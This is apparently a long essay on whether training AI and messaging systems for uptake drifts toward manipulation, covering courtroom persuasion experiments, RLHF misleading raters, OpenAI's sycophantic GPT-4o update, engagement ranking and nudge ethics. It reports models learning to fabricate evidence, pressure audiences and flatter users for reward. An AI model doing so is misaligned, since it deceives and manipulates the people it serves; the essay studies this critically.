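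The more serious limitation for studying drift is that Dalmiere and colleagues measured how far opinions moved but didn't compare the texts' accuracy or the appeals they used. A model can become more manipulative without becoming more persuasive, or the reverse.

Better-known evidence from real people is disputed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, argues that training on human feedback can unintentionally teach models to mislead the people who rate them. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* attributes much of that result to bugs in the training setup. One experiment with the bugs corrected found no support for the original claims. The post still accepts the general argument that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

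### An audience that believes what it hears

The main weakness of the courtroom experiment is in the juror's instructions, which warn that the prosecutor may reveal only part of the evidence but add that "the evidence they do reveal is always true." A juror who believes this has no reason to suspect that the prosecutor made evidence up.

Suppose real signed confessions turn up in half of the cases with a guilty defendant and in one in 200 of those with an innocent one. If prosecutors never lie, a juror who starts out 10 percent sure of guilt should be about 92 percent sure after hearing of a confession. If the juror knows that prosecutors invent a confession in a fifth of the cases that lack one, hearing of a confession should make the juror only about 25 percent sure. Much of the reward for inventing a confession therefore comes from the juror's trust in prosecutors.

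Wei and colleagues got similar results for their remedies when they tested the models on a different juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This suggests that the results don't depend much on which model acts as juror, but the second juror had the same instructions and so was no less trusting. Repeating the training with the sentence deleted from those instructions would be a cheap and informative experiment, as would adding a defence lawyer.

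Similarly, El and Zou's simulated voters compared two speeches without seeing the biography behind them, so they couldn't tell which figures a model had added. El and Zou point out that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication. The simulated audience was also odd because some voters' biographies described fictional characters, including Dorothy from The Wizard of Oz.

Real people may not be much harder to fool, though. In the trials with elite debaters, false claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and people barely noticed when more of the claims were false. Patients may be especially trusting of a text from their own health department because they expect official messages to be true. The gullible juror may therefore be a fair model of how they would respond, at least until a scandal damages that trust.

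In the closest comparable experiment with real people, Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to choose among a chatbot's replies. This cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in open models, a change in the same direction as in the courtroom experiment but far smaller. Part of the difference is probably that the reward model only filtered the chatbot's replies, whereas the prosecutor could learn to write new kinds. We can't tell from the two experiments how much of the rest is due to the audience.

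Developers can also build a simulated audience that resists manipulation. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated person a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of being pushed. Commands and repetition make these people more resistant, and if the persuader repeats a strategy more than twice without progress, it permanently stops working. The conversations cover healthcare, money, work, education and personal relationships.

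After each reply, the simulated person privately answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands their worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether they feel more open than before. The reward depends partly on how the answers change. In new conversations, the model trained this way won full agreement 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 35.8 percent for the best model trained without these questions.

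Blunt demands, which were associated with success in the courtroom, should lose the persuader votes with this audience. Two developers could therefore train the same model for the same goal and get opposite kinds of drift, depending on what they had assumed about people. But none of the three questions covers whether people felt pressured or whether the persuader's claims are true, so an invented statistic that addressed someone's main worry could get a yes to all three.

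### Little sign so far of a general turn to emotion

The training experiments offer little evidence that rewarding uptake fills health and charity messages with fear, guilt and sad stories, though this is often the worry. The best-supported change is fabrication, followed by blunt pressure, as when the prosecutor tells the juror what to believe. The equivalent in a flu text might be "You have no reason left to refuse."

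The use of emotion may still have changed. Wei and colleagues' before-and-after comparison covers the 11 misaligned strategies, not guilt, fear or storytelling, so the trained prosecutor could have doubled its appeals to fear without affecting the main result. But it had little incentive to do so, because the juror it addressed was instructed to calculate probabilities.

The rise in populist language comes closest to an emotional shift. One candidate's speech originally called him a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Such language invites anger at another group, and it increased with both of El and Zou's audiences. But the increase was a few percentage points, in political speeches to voters played by a language model. The flattery and blame that Mateo received are emotional, but Williams and colleagues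 had set up the vulnerable users to reward that kind of validation.

A direct test would start with a model that can write all six flu messages. Researchers would train one copy on recorded vaccinations and another on randomly chosen messages, then compare the appeals and false claims that the two copies write. They would need far more patients than the reserved-dose trial, which was too small to detect the usual effect of a change in wording.

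## What deployed messaging systems have come to say

Campaigns, news sites and social media companies have been optimizing messages on real people for more than a decade. This gives their records an advantage over the training experiments, which mostly used small models and simulated audiences. Many of the messages are emotional, pushy or misleading, as critics of uptake rewards would predict. But people wrote, copied and selected most of them, so it is hard to tell how much of this the feedback caused.

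### Fundraising emails in 2020

Mathur, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and political organizations during the 2020 US election cycle. They counted six tactics for getting people to open an email. Three deceive people through the email program, for example by filling in the "from" field so that the message looks like part of an ongoing conversation. The other three, which include sensational clickbait, aren't directly deceptive but rely on curiosity and pressure. The median active sender used the deceptive tactics 5 percent of the time and the other three 37 percent of the time.

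A fake reply counts as manipulation on almost any account, because it gives people a false belief. Clickbait is less clear, because it holds back the point of the message, which on Noggle's account is manipulative only if it draws attention away from something that matters more. Some of the emails were worse once opened, with misleading claims that another donor would match any gift, which gave people false evidence about what a donation achieves.

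Feedback played some part in this. Mathur and colleagues collected emails from different places in the United States, which let them show that senders refined the tactics through A/B testing. But researchers can't tell from the frequencies alone how much the testing mattered. Suppose a campaign's staff write two subject lines for each email, test both, and send the winner to everyone else. If 37 percent of the winners are clickbait, the staff may have written clickbait 37 percent of the time, and the test made no difference. Or they may have written it only 21 percent of the time, and the test picked it whenever it was available. Researchers would need the losing subject lines as well to tell which happened.

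Campaigns also copy one another. Blue State, a digital agency, observed after the election that many campaign emails looked similar and that the tactics were often deliberate. A campaign that sees a rival put "re:" in front of a subject line can do the same without testing anything.

### Headlines at Upworthy

Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 and famous for its clickbait, kept its losing headlines. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site then showed the most promising ones to different visitors at random and counted clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests from 2013 to 2015.

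Each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate of an average headline by 2.3 percent, from about 1.39 to 1.42 clicks per hundred views. Each positive word lowered it by about 1 percent. Headlines with words associated with sadness got more clicks, those with words associated with fear got fewer, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. On these results, a system rewarded for clicks would have learned to use sad words rather than frightening ones.

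Upworthy's headlines nonetheless contained slightly more positive words than negative ones, perhaps partly because the site presented itself as a positive news outlet and its editors wrote every headline it tested. The count also includes the headlines that lost their tests.

Another reason is that a single test was far too small to detect the effect of one word. The average headline got about 3,800 views and 52 clicks, and chance alone would typically move that by seven clicks either way. One extra negative word added about one click, so the headline containing it would have beaten an otherwise equal one only about 55 percent of the time. An editor who kept each winner would hardly have noticed the pattern, but a reward model trained on all 12,448 tests could have detected it, much as AdLlama's reward model learned from old Facebook ads. Switching from separate A/B tests to a trained model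 could therefore cause drift even if the audience's reactions stayed the same.

The preference for negative words may not extend to other audiences. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* combines more than 150,000 headline experiments from 398 news platforms. On average, negative wording made no difference to engagement, though the effect varied greatly between platforms. Follow-up experiments traced this variation to what readers wanted. Negative language could attract people reading for enjoyment, while people looking for credible information tended to suspect manipulation and click less. Patients reading a text from their health department are probably more like the people looking for credible information, so their feedback might discourage alarming language.

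### What Twitter's algorithm selected

Social media companies use feedback to choose among messages that other people have written. Twitter's ranking algorithm, for example, predicted whether a user would reply to a tweet, repost it or linger on it, and showed the tweets with the highest predicted engagement first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets it chose with those people would have seen without it.

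In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each one, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order.

The tweets Twitter's algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more hostile to the other political side and left readers feeling worse about it. Participants said they wanted to see the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological feed's. Yet in Twitter's own tests, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site.

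This is better evidence about feedback than the email study, because the comparison feed controls for whom each person had chosen to follow. It may understate the effect, because if people had already learned that angry tweets get attention, the chronological feed would have contained more anger too. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that a more recent study of the same platform, now called X, also found that its algorithm favours posts that provoke anger.

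Asking people what they want to see only partly solved the problem. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about 20 tweets per person by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and partisan, but most of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A campaign that optimized its messages for ratings instead of clicks might likewise end up with ones that its supporters enjoy and its opponents would consider unfair.

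Changing the ranking rule may work better. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month field test of an algorithm that showed fewer posts from extreme, very frequent posters and more posts likely to lead to constructive discussion. The algorithm reduced people's exposure to toxic posts without reducing their enjoyment of the platform.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In these older systems, feedback could only select from what people had written. In 2025 OpenAI reported a case in which feedback helped change what a widely used model wrote. On April 25 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the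 update on April 28.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that ratings can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

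A modest change in weights can do this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a flattering reply scores 3 points lower than a frank one on the main signal and 4 points higher on user ratings. If ratings make up 40 percent of the total reward, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points lower overall. At 50 percent it scores 0.5 points higher, and training starts to favour it. A health department that combined a reward for accuracy with a reward for vaccinations could pass a similar threshold without noticing.

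The episode looks like drift in a deployed system, since OpenAI had not asked for a more sycophantic model and could compare it with the previous version. But the update also included newer data and changes to the model's memory, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison with the same model trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change the ratings caused.

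The ratings in the GPT-4o case rewarded users' satisfaction rather than uptake, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The case is therefore a more relevant warning for a department that trains its AI on patient satisfaction than for one that trains it on whether patients get vaccinated.

Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. A small A/B test showed that users liked the new version, and OpenAI released it. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged. A department that trained a model to increase vaccinations and then checked it by counting vaccinations would have the same problem.

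OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later account, it also promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good.

### Chatbots in everyday conversations

A health department that wants to train a model for uptake will probably start with a commercial one, so it matters which appeals these models already use. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in models' answers to ordinary requests for information or advice. They took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums about marketing, politics, mental health and explanations of everyday things, turned each post into a question, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model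 played the user, and another labelled the techniques using a list of 40.

Nearly every reply contained at least one technique. The most common was logical appeal, in 68.9 percent of replies, followed by framing, in 34.3 percent. In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53.1 percent of replies, compared with 19.6 percent overall, and appeals to positive emotion were also more common.

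The list of techniques counts giving a reason as persuasion, so finding persuasion in nearly every reply is less alarming than it sounds. Encouraging someone who is depressed is also normal kindness, though Poungpeth and colleagues worry that too much affirmation could validate harmful beliefs or discourage people from seeking professional help. The labels are less reliable for rare techniques, which include several of those that matter most for manipulation. Two human annotators agreed well overall, but only moderately when every technique counted equally.

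Logical appeals were much less common in human replies to the same Reddit posts than in the models' replies, appearing in only 22.6 percent of 372 comments. Appeals to negative emotion were about 10 percentage points more common in the human comments, and threats appeared only there. But the human sample consisted of the ten most upvoted comments on each post, so the difference could reflect how people write, what Reddit users vote for, or both.

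When the researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible, logical appeals rose to 77.4 percent of replies and framing rose by 18 points. Prompts for users to think the question through for themselves fell from about 21 percent to under 4 percent. The models didn't turn to fear or guilt, so someone checking a chatbot only for emotional appeals would miss this drop.

These results suggest that a department's starting model would favour information, at least in conversation. Short messages may be different. In the trial by Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-4.1 wrote single messages promoting a bowel cancer test, and appeals to social norms scored higher than facts. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) draws a related contrast between chatbots that argue calmly from evidence and campaign emails and texts designed to provoke emotion. Some of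 that contrast may arise because subject lines hold so little text.

The kinds of appeal also vary by model. Qwen3 appealed to positive emotion 11 percentage points more often than the five-model average, while Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeals 9 points more often. Two departments using different models could therefore send quite different messages, even before either had collected any responses.

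### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns began using AI on a large scale in the 2026 midterm elections. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by October 11. Sponsors had spent more than $137 million on them, up from less than $50,000 on AI ads in 2024 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). By mid-November the total had reached $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

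Many of these ads were deceptive. In the Texas Senate race, an ad for the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave. Other Republican ads placed opponents next to figures such as Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) says campaigns use AI almost exclusively to attack opponents.

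The invented speech resembles the invented confession in the courtroom experiment, but it probably came about differently. The prosecutor model learned to fabricate because fabrication earned a reward. People on Paxton's side presumably decided to invent a speech for Talarico, then used AI to make the video. Several strategists cited in the Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* also value AI for saving time and money, which has little to do with what persuades voters.

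Republican campaigns and groups made 81 percent of the ads that the Wesleyan researchers had found by October. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favourably to AI ads, because leaders such as Donald Trump have supported the AI industry. If he is right, how campaigns expected voters to react did influence what they made, but through strategists' judgment rather than training.

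The known ads are also a skewed sample. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified them by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for visible signs of AI. A fake speech by a Senate candidate is more likely to make the news than an accurate email drafted by a chatbot. More than half of campaign consultants say they use AI regularly, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, so the count probably misses most AI-assisted messages. The known ads therefore can't be used to estimate what share of AI-written campaign messages are deceptive.

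Ridout also worries that voters will stop believing anything they see. A campaign rewarded for winning its own race would have little reason to avoid this, because the loss of trust would hurt every candidate and last beyond election day.

This coverage doesn't make clear whether any campaign trained a model on voters' responses. The Wesleyan release covers who paid for the ads, how much they spent and whether the ads had a disclaimer, but not how sponsors tested them. Health agencies are also hard to assess, because Harrison's review found few accounts of everyday AI use. AdLlama is a documented example of training on people's responses, but it comes from commercial advertising.

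Current disclosure rules wouldn't settle the question. More than 70 percent of the AI videos had no disclaimer. By early 2026, 28 states had passed laws on AI in political ads, but most of those laws focus on disclosing that an ad used AI. A campaign could train a model on a month of donations and label every resulting ad correctly, but the label would be the same as on an ad a volunteer made with AI in an afternoon. To detect drift, outsiders would need the drafts the model wrote before and after training, the response data it learned from, and a record of which drafts the staff rejected.

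## What public bodies may do to raise uptake

Even if outsiders could see every draft a model wrote, someone would still have to decide which ones a health department may send. Philosophers did much of the relevant work in debates about nudges, years before language models could write convincing messages. They disagree about how far a government may use people's habits and weaknesses to get them to act, even for their own good.

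### Nudging in public

The debate grew rapidly from 2008, when the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published *Nudge*. One of their main examples is Save More Tomorrow, a scheme that asks employees to commit next year's pay rise to their pensions but lets them refuse. *The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) explains that the scheme works because people find it easier to give up money they have never held, and easier to show willpower about the future than about the present.

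Sunstein's basic defence of nudging, in *Nudging and Choice Architecture* (2015), is that nobody can avoid influencing choices. A cafeteria has to put some food first, and a flu text has to have some wording. He therefore thinks it reasonable to object to particular nudges by governments but not to nudging in general. This is a good answer to anyone who wants a neutral flu text, but it does little to justify the grandmother text, because a department can easily send a reminder that doesn't mention grandmothers.

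Thaler and Sunstein adopt the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle to exclude bad nudges. The principle forbids a government to choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. They adopt it partly because a government that hides its methods risks embarrassment when they come out, but mainly because they think a government should respect the people it governs.

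The principle clearly excludes the invented 97 percent, since no department could announce that it had made the number up. It is less helpful for judging appeals to guilt, because one department might be ashamed of the grandmother text while another might defend it publicly. Hansen and Jespersen argue in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (2013) that passing the publicity test doesn't necessarily make a nudge acceptable. Sunstein partly agrees. In *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), he says that a convincing objection is unlikely if a nudge has a legitimate goal and is fully transparent, but he makes an exception for manipulation, especially if people haven't consented to it.

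### Control over one's own thinking

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, made one of the best-known objections to nudges. They grant that nudges leave people's options almost untouched, but they think that a push other than rational persuasion can reduce people's autonomy, meaning their control over their own evaluations and deliberation. Their actions then partly reflect the government's tactics instead of their own judgment.

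On this view, a nudge can be worse than a law. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine knows about the fine and decides to obey. Suppose a government got people to brush their teeth by flashing hidden messages during television programmes. Nobody would be fined, but viewers would lose some control over their own thinking, and the government could easily abuse the method.

Hausman and Welch accept some nudges, such as cooling-off periods, which counteract hasty decisions without pushing people towards either option. They are also more tolerant of a nudge when people would have decided just as badly without it. An ordinary flu reminder does fairly well by these standards because, although it favours the shot, it mainly counteracts forgetting. The grandmother text does worse if the guilt is out of proportion, because it adds a new distortion.

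Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms designed to respond to such reasons. He therefore rejects the assumption that nudges bypass reasoning. For example, people may treat a preselected option as a recommendation. Patients who read "A dose is reserved for you" might likewise infer that their clinic recommends the shot, which is a good reason to have it.

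This defence works only if the wording reflects what the clinic thinks. A text saying a dose is reserved for her gives a patient some evidence about her own case if a doctor reserves doses for those who need them most, but not if software adds the phrase to every text because it raises uptake.

In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy describes a narrower group, "nudges to reason", which change behaviour by making people more responsive to genuine evidence. A department might ask someone whom sceptical parents trust to deliver a correction about vaccine safety, so that the parents don't dismiss it. Levy acknowledges that critics may still object, since the evidence is equally good whoever delivers it.

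The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig argue for "boosts", which improve people's ability to decide for themselves. A boost for flu patients might teach them to ask "out of how many?" when they see a health statistic. They could then use the skill on later texts and on advertisements. But a boost may lower uptake, because some patients who understand the numbers will decide that the shot isn't worth the trip. If it does, training for uptake would select against it.

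### What the patient already wanted

Bovens asks whether a nudge helps people do what they already want overall. It often does when ignorance, inertia, weak will or queasiness is stopping them, as with people who are happy to donate their organs but hate thinking about it. He worries more when someone has good reason to think the general advice doesn't apply to them, or when the nudge benefits society but may leave the person worse off, as can happen with giving to charity.

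Hausman (2022) points out in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that calling a choice flawed requires some standard of correctness. A health department can at least ask whether patients want to avoid flu, but a charity has no comparable standard for how much people should give.

An uptake reward counts every extra vaccination equally, whether the patient had forgotten to go or had decided against it. Suppose a plain reminder gets 30 extra patients per thousand vaccinated, all of whom had meant to go and forgotten. A guilt text gets 40, but 25 of them had considered the shot and decided against it. Training on that reward will favour the guilt text, even though the reminder helped more people do what they wanted.

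Nudges may also do harm in the long term. A government that keeps nudging people may make them less able to look after themselves, much as a teacher who keeps raising her voice may have to shout louder every year. Bovens calls this "infantilisation" and says that whether it happens is an empirical question that would be hard to study. A three-month test of flu texts, for example, couldn't answer it.

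### Noticing a nudge and resisting it

A government can be open about nudges in two ways, which Bovens calls type and token transparency. Type transparency means the government announces the general methods it uses, while token transparency means people can recognize each nudge when they encounter it.

Bovens asks that a watchful person be able to spot a nudge and work out its purpose. He thinks a general announcement isn't enough, because a government could announce that it uses subliminal images and nobody would notice the images themselves. But he doesn't require a sign beside the salad bar explaining why the salad comes first. The requirement protects citizens who never agreed to nudging and lets them raise the alarm if the government goes too far.

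The bioethicist Yashar Saghai puts more weight on whether people can easily resist an influence. On his account, it preserves freedom of choice if they can become aware of the pressure and hold back without much effort. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that a nudge need not be transparent for people to be able to resist it.

The flu texts show why it helps to separate these questions. A patient who has firmly decided against the shot can ignore "A dose is reserved for you" even without knowing why a behavioural scientist chose those words. The grandmother text may be harder to ignore, even though anyone can see how it works.

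### Trials of disclosed nudges

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 23 publications with 15,855 participants, found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. If a hidden nudge got 30 percent of patients vaccinated, an effect of that size would mean about 35 percent with disclosure. The meta-analysis tested Bovens's idea that nudges "work best in the dark", so demanding more openness would make them less effective.

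That figure is uncertain because different corrections for publication bias put the effect at −0.09, −0.04 or 0.40, which would mean anything from 27 to 47 percent of patients. Some disclosures also asked participants to help the researchers, which may have increased compliance by itself. When Bruns and colleagues looked only at studies that included a group without a nudge, they found no difference between disclosed and hidden nudges. The trials give little reason to expect disclosure to make a nudge much less effective, but they are also poor evidence that it helps.

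Nearly nine in ten of the results concern defaults, meaning options that apply unless people choose something else, and only two of the studies took place in the field. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) describes a few trials with messages more like the flu texts. In one charity experiment, disclosure didn't change the effect of a message about social norms or a moral appeal, but disclosing a default cut the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus from 62 to 50 percent. In a vaccination study, disclosure didn't change the effect of three nudges, but none of them had raised intentions in the first place.

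Many participants also miss the disclosure. In several studies, about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In two experiments with a preselected option, about a third of participants noticed the preselection when nobody mentioned it, and almost 60 percent did when a message pointed it out. So disclosed nudges may keep working partly because many people still don't notice them.

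The timing of disclosure seems to affect trust. Some studies found that telling people about a nudge beforehand didn't change their opinion of whoever was behind it, while others found that opinions worsened when people learned about it afterwards. A department that plans to text the same patients every winter therefore has a practical reason to tell them about any nudge beforehand.

### Persuading patients or informing them

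Public health has a similar dispute over whether messages should persuade or inform. A slogan like "masks save lives" is meant to get people to wear masks and does little to help them weigh the evidence. Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022), in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, consider both goals reasonable but point out that they can conflict.

Oxman and colleagues consider persuasion easier to justify when a behaviour greatly affects other people, when the risk is high and when the evidence is clear. They compare the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, whose advantages clearly outweigh its disadvantages, with breast cancer screening, where the balance is unclear for some women. Before trying to persuade anyone, an authority should be confident that most well-informed people would agree with its reasons. Rossi and Yudell (2012) similarly conclude in *The use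 of persuasion in public health communication* that persuasion is a problem in some circumstances but not inherently.

By these standards, a health department running a flu campaign has a good case for persuading care-home staff, who could infect frail residents, and a weaker one for persuading a healthy thirty-year-old who lives alone. In an emergency, a department may have to persuade people before the evidence is complete, but Oxman and colleagues think it should still admit what it doesn't know.

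Health campaigns can also do harm that a count of vaccinations would miss. Frightening messages about HIV contributed to stigma, and campaigns against obesity may have led people to blame and shame those the campaigns were supposed to help. If a health department plays down uncertainty about side effects and a serious one turns up later, people may trust the department less and refuse the next vaccine.

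Brown (2024) takes a stricter view in *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, arguing that communication about health risks should aim to inform people, particularly when the risk is mainly to themselves. Brown objects most to persuasion that looks like neutral information. For example, a leaflet might say that a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25 percent and carries a 0.1 percent risk of liver injury. The first number is a relative reduction, while the second is an absolute risk. If four people in a thousand would otherwise have had a heart attack, the drug prevents one heart attack and causes one liver injury for every thousand people who take it.

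People usually assume that someone who gives them information hasn't left out anything important. Sneaky persuasion exploits this assumption and could weaken it for everyone. We expect a used-car salesman to keep quiet about a car's faults, but we would feel betrayed if a friend did the same. Brown accepts that some people may see health agencies as more like the salesman, but thinks agencies should meet the expectations of those who trust them. She thinks emergencies may justify exceptions, mostly where other people could suffer serious harm.

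Brown's argument is strongest against the text that reports only the best of five vaccine trials, because that text looks exactly like balanced information. The grandmother text is at least an open attempt to persuade, although Brown doesn't claim that openness makes shaming acceptable.

Consent is another reason to care about what a text leaves out. Doctors must tell patients about important risks before treating them, but public health communicators have no equivalent legal duty, because advice isn't a physical intervention. A flu text from a clinic is somewhere in between. The nurse still needs the patient's consent before giving the shot, but a patient who arrives believing the 97 percent figure may not listen carefully to the risks.

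Both positions reject distorted evidence. Oxman and colleagues consider it manipulative to withhold important information about a serious side effect, even when a vaccine's benefits far outweigh its harms. The positions differ on whether a department may emphasize accurate reasons on one side. For a text message, the dispute may be about whether the department can put the side effects behind a link. Oxman and colleagues want the key message up front and the details easy to find, so they would probably accept a link if it led to a balanced account.

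### Why governments need to be more careful with votes

A government can usually use evidence to defend the goal of a vaccination campaign. It can't do this for an election or a disputed policy, because well-informed people disagree about the right outcome. Oxman and colleagues' test would therefore rule out most official persuasion on such questions.

An optimized turnout campaign can favour one side even if it only encourages people to vote. Suppose a text raises turnout by three percentage points among one party's supporters and by one point among the other's, and each party has 100,000 supporters. The first party gains a net 2,000 votes. A system rewarded for turnout could widen the gap by sending more texts to the people who respond best. An election office could reduce the problem by sending everyone the same text and checking how it affects different groups.

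The letters that listed the neighbours' voting records would pass Bovens's transparency test. But where voting is voluntary, an election office that sent them would be using official records to shame people for a choice they are entitled to make.

Policy advocacy is riskier still, because a government that campaigns for its own policies is trying to shape the opinions by which voters judge it. Officials have to explain what they are doing and why, but if they can also train a model on whatever wins support, voters' approval becomes much weaker evidence that the policy is good. Bovens similarly worries that a government allowed to use subliminal images against obesity could slip in advertisements for itself before the next election.

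Political parties, campaign groups and charities don't have to be neutral, and most people expect them to argue for their own side, but they have no right to deceive. A public body must also avoid deception, and it has to ask whether it should be seeking a particular response at all.

### When nobody chose the appeal

The publicity principle is easiest to apply when an official has chosen a policy for reasons they could explain. If a trained model starts writing texts that appeal to guilt, the department can explain why it trained the model, but perhaps nobody had any reason for using guilt except that it scored well. Oxman and colleagues think an authority that decides to persuade should publish its criteria and its judgment on each, but the department may not have made any such judgments about the guilt texts.

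The usual appeal to good intentions also becomes weaker. Hausman and Welch admit that attempts at rational persuasion may succeed because of a soft smile or an air of authority, but they still see a huge difference between trying to persuade someone with facts and trying to exploit a weakness. An optimizer need not have either aim, so the department can claim to be persuading people with facts only if its staff have checked the messages.

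Personalized messages are also harder for the public to scrutinize. Everyone in a cafeteria queue can see that the carrots are at eye level. A patient may notice that her text uses guilt, but she can't see that her neighbour received trial results instead. She also can't tell whether the system picked guilt for her because similar patients had given in to it. If the model writes a different text for each of 50,000 patients, an official reading one per minute will need about 21 working weeks to read them all.

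*The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt, 2017) describes critics' fear that nudges are hard to bring under individual and democratic control, and so give governments power that citizens can't check. Optimization could make this worse, but software can also store every draft, its score and the group that received it, whereas a human copywriter may not remember why she dropped a draft. A parliament or a court could then demand those records.

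### What current rules say about the six messages

Some of the strictest rules on misleading health claims apply to companies but not to health authorities. Oxman and colleagues give two examples, an EU directive that bans misleading and aggressive advertising and British guidance that says advertisements for medicines must not exaggerate. They also describe an American case. The Food and Drug Administration required the makers of the flu drugs Tamiflu and Relenza to say on their labels that the drugs had not been proven to reduce complications, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could claim that the drugs reduced complications and saved lives.

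Article 5 of the EU's AI Act does apply to public bodies. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only if this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The invented 97 percent is deceptive and may well change what patients do, but it probably isn't banned if it only leads them to have a safe vaccine. An invented figure about a dangerous treatment could be banned.

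The Act would at least prevent a department from escaping responsibility by blaming the algorithm. Article 5 covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if nobody had that objective. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or human feedback without anyone intending it. The guidelines also leave lawful persuasion outside the ban.

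Akbulut and colleagues used a lower threshold for harm in their own trials, partly because researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm on participants, and partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. For example, if a health service slightly misled a million patients, each patient might be fine, but the service would have a problem once they found out.

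Two AI developers have stricter honesty rules, though these mainly concern how a model treats the person it is talking to. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should not lie to users or manipulate them to pursue its own agenda. The Spec allows general political persuasion but forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, limits its model Claude to legitimate ways of changing minds, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. It also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which is close to the publicity principle.

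The table shows how these rules would probably apply if a department's chatbot sent the six messages to a patient. The documents set out general principles, so several of the entries are debatable.

| Message | Article 5 of the EU AI Act | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial results | Not banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Patient's true story | Not banned | Allowed | Allowed if relevant to the patient's risk |
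| Frightening image with advice | Not banned without significant harm | Allowed if accurate | Allowed if the fear fits the facts |
| Reserved dose, true | Not banned | Probably allowed | Doubtful if it exploits a bias |
| Grandmother and guilt | Not banned without significant harm | Doubtful | Allowed only if the guilt fits the facts |
| Invented 97 percent | Not banned without significant harm | Forbidden | Forbidden |

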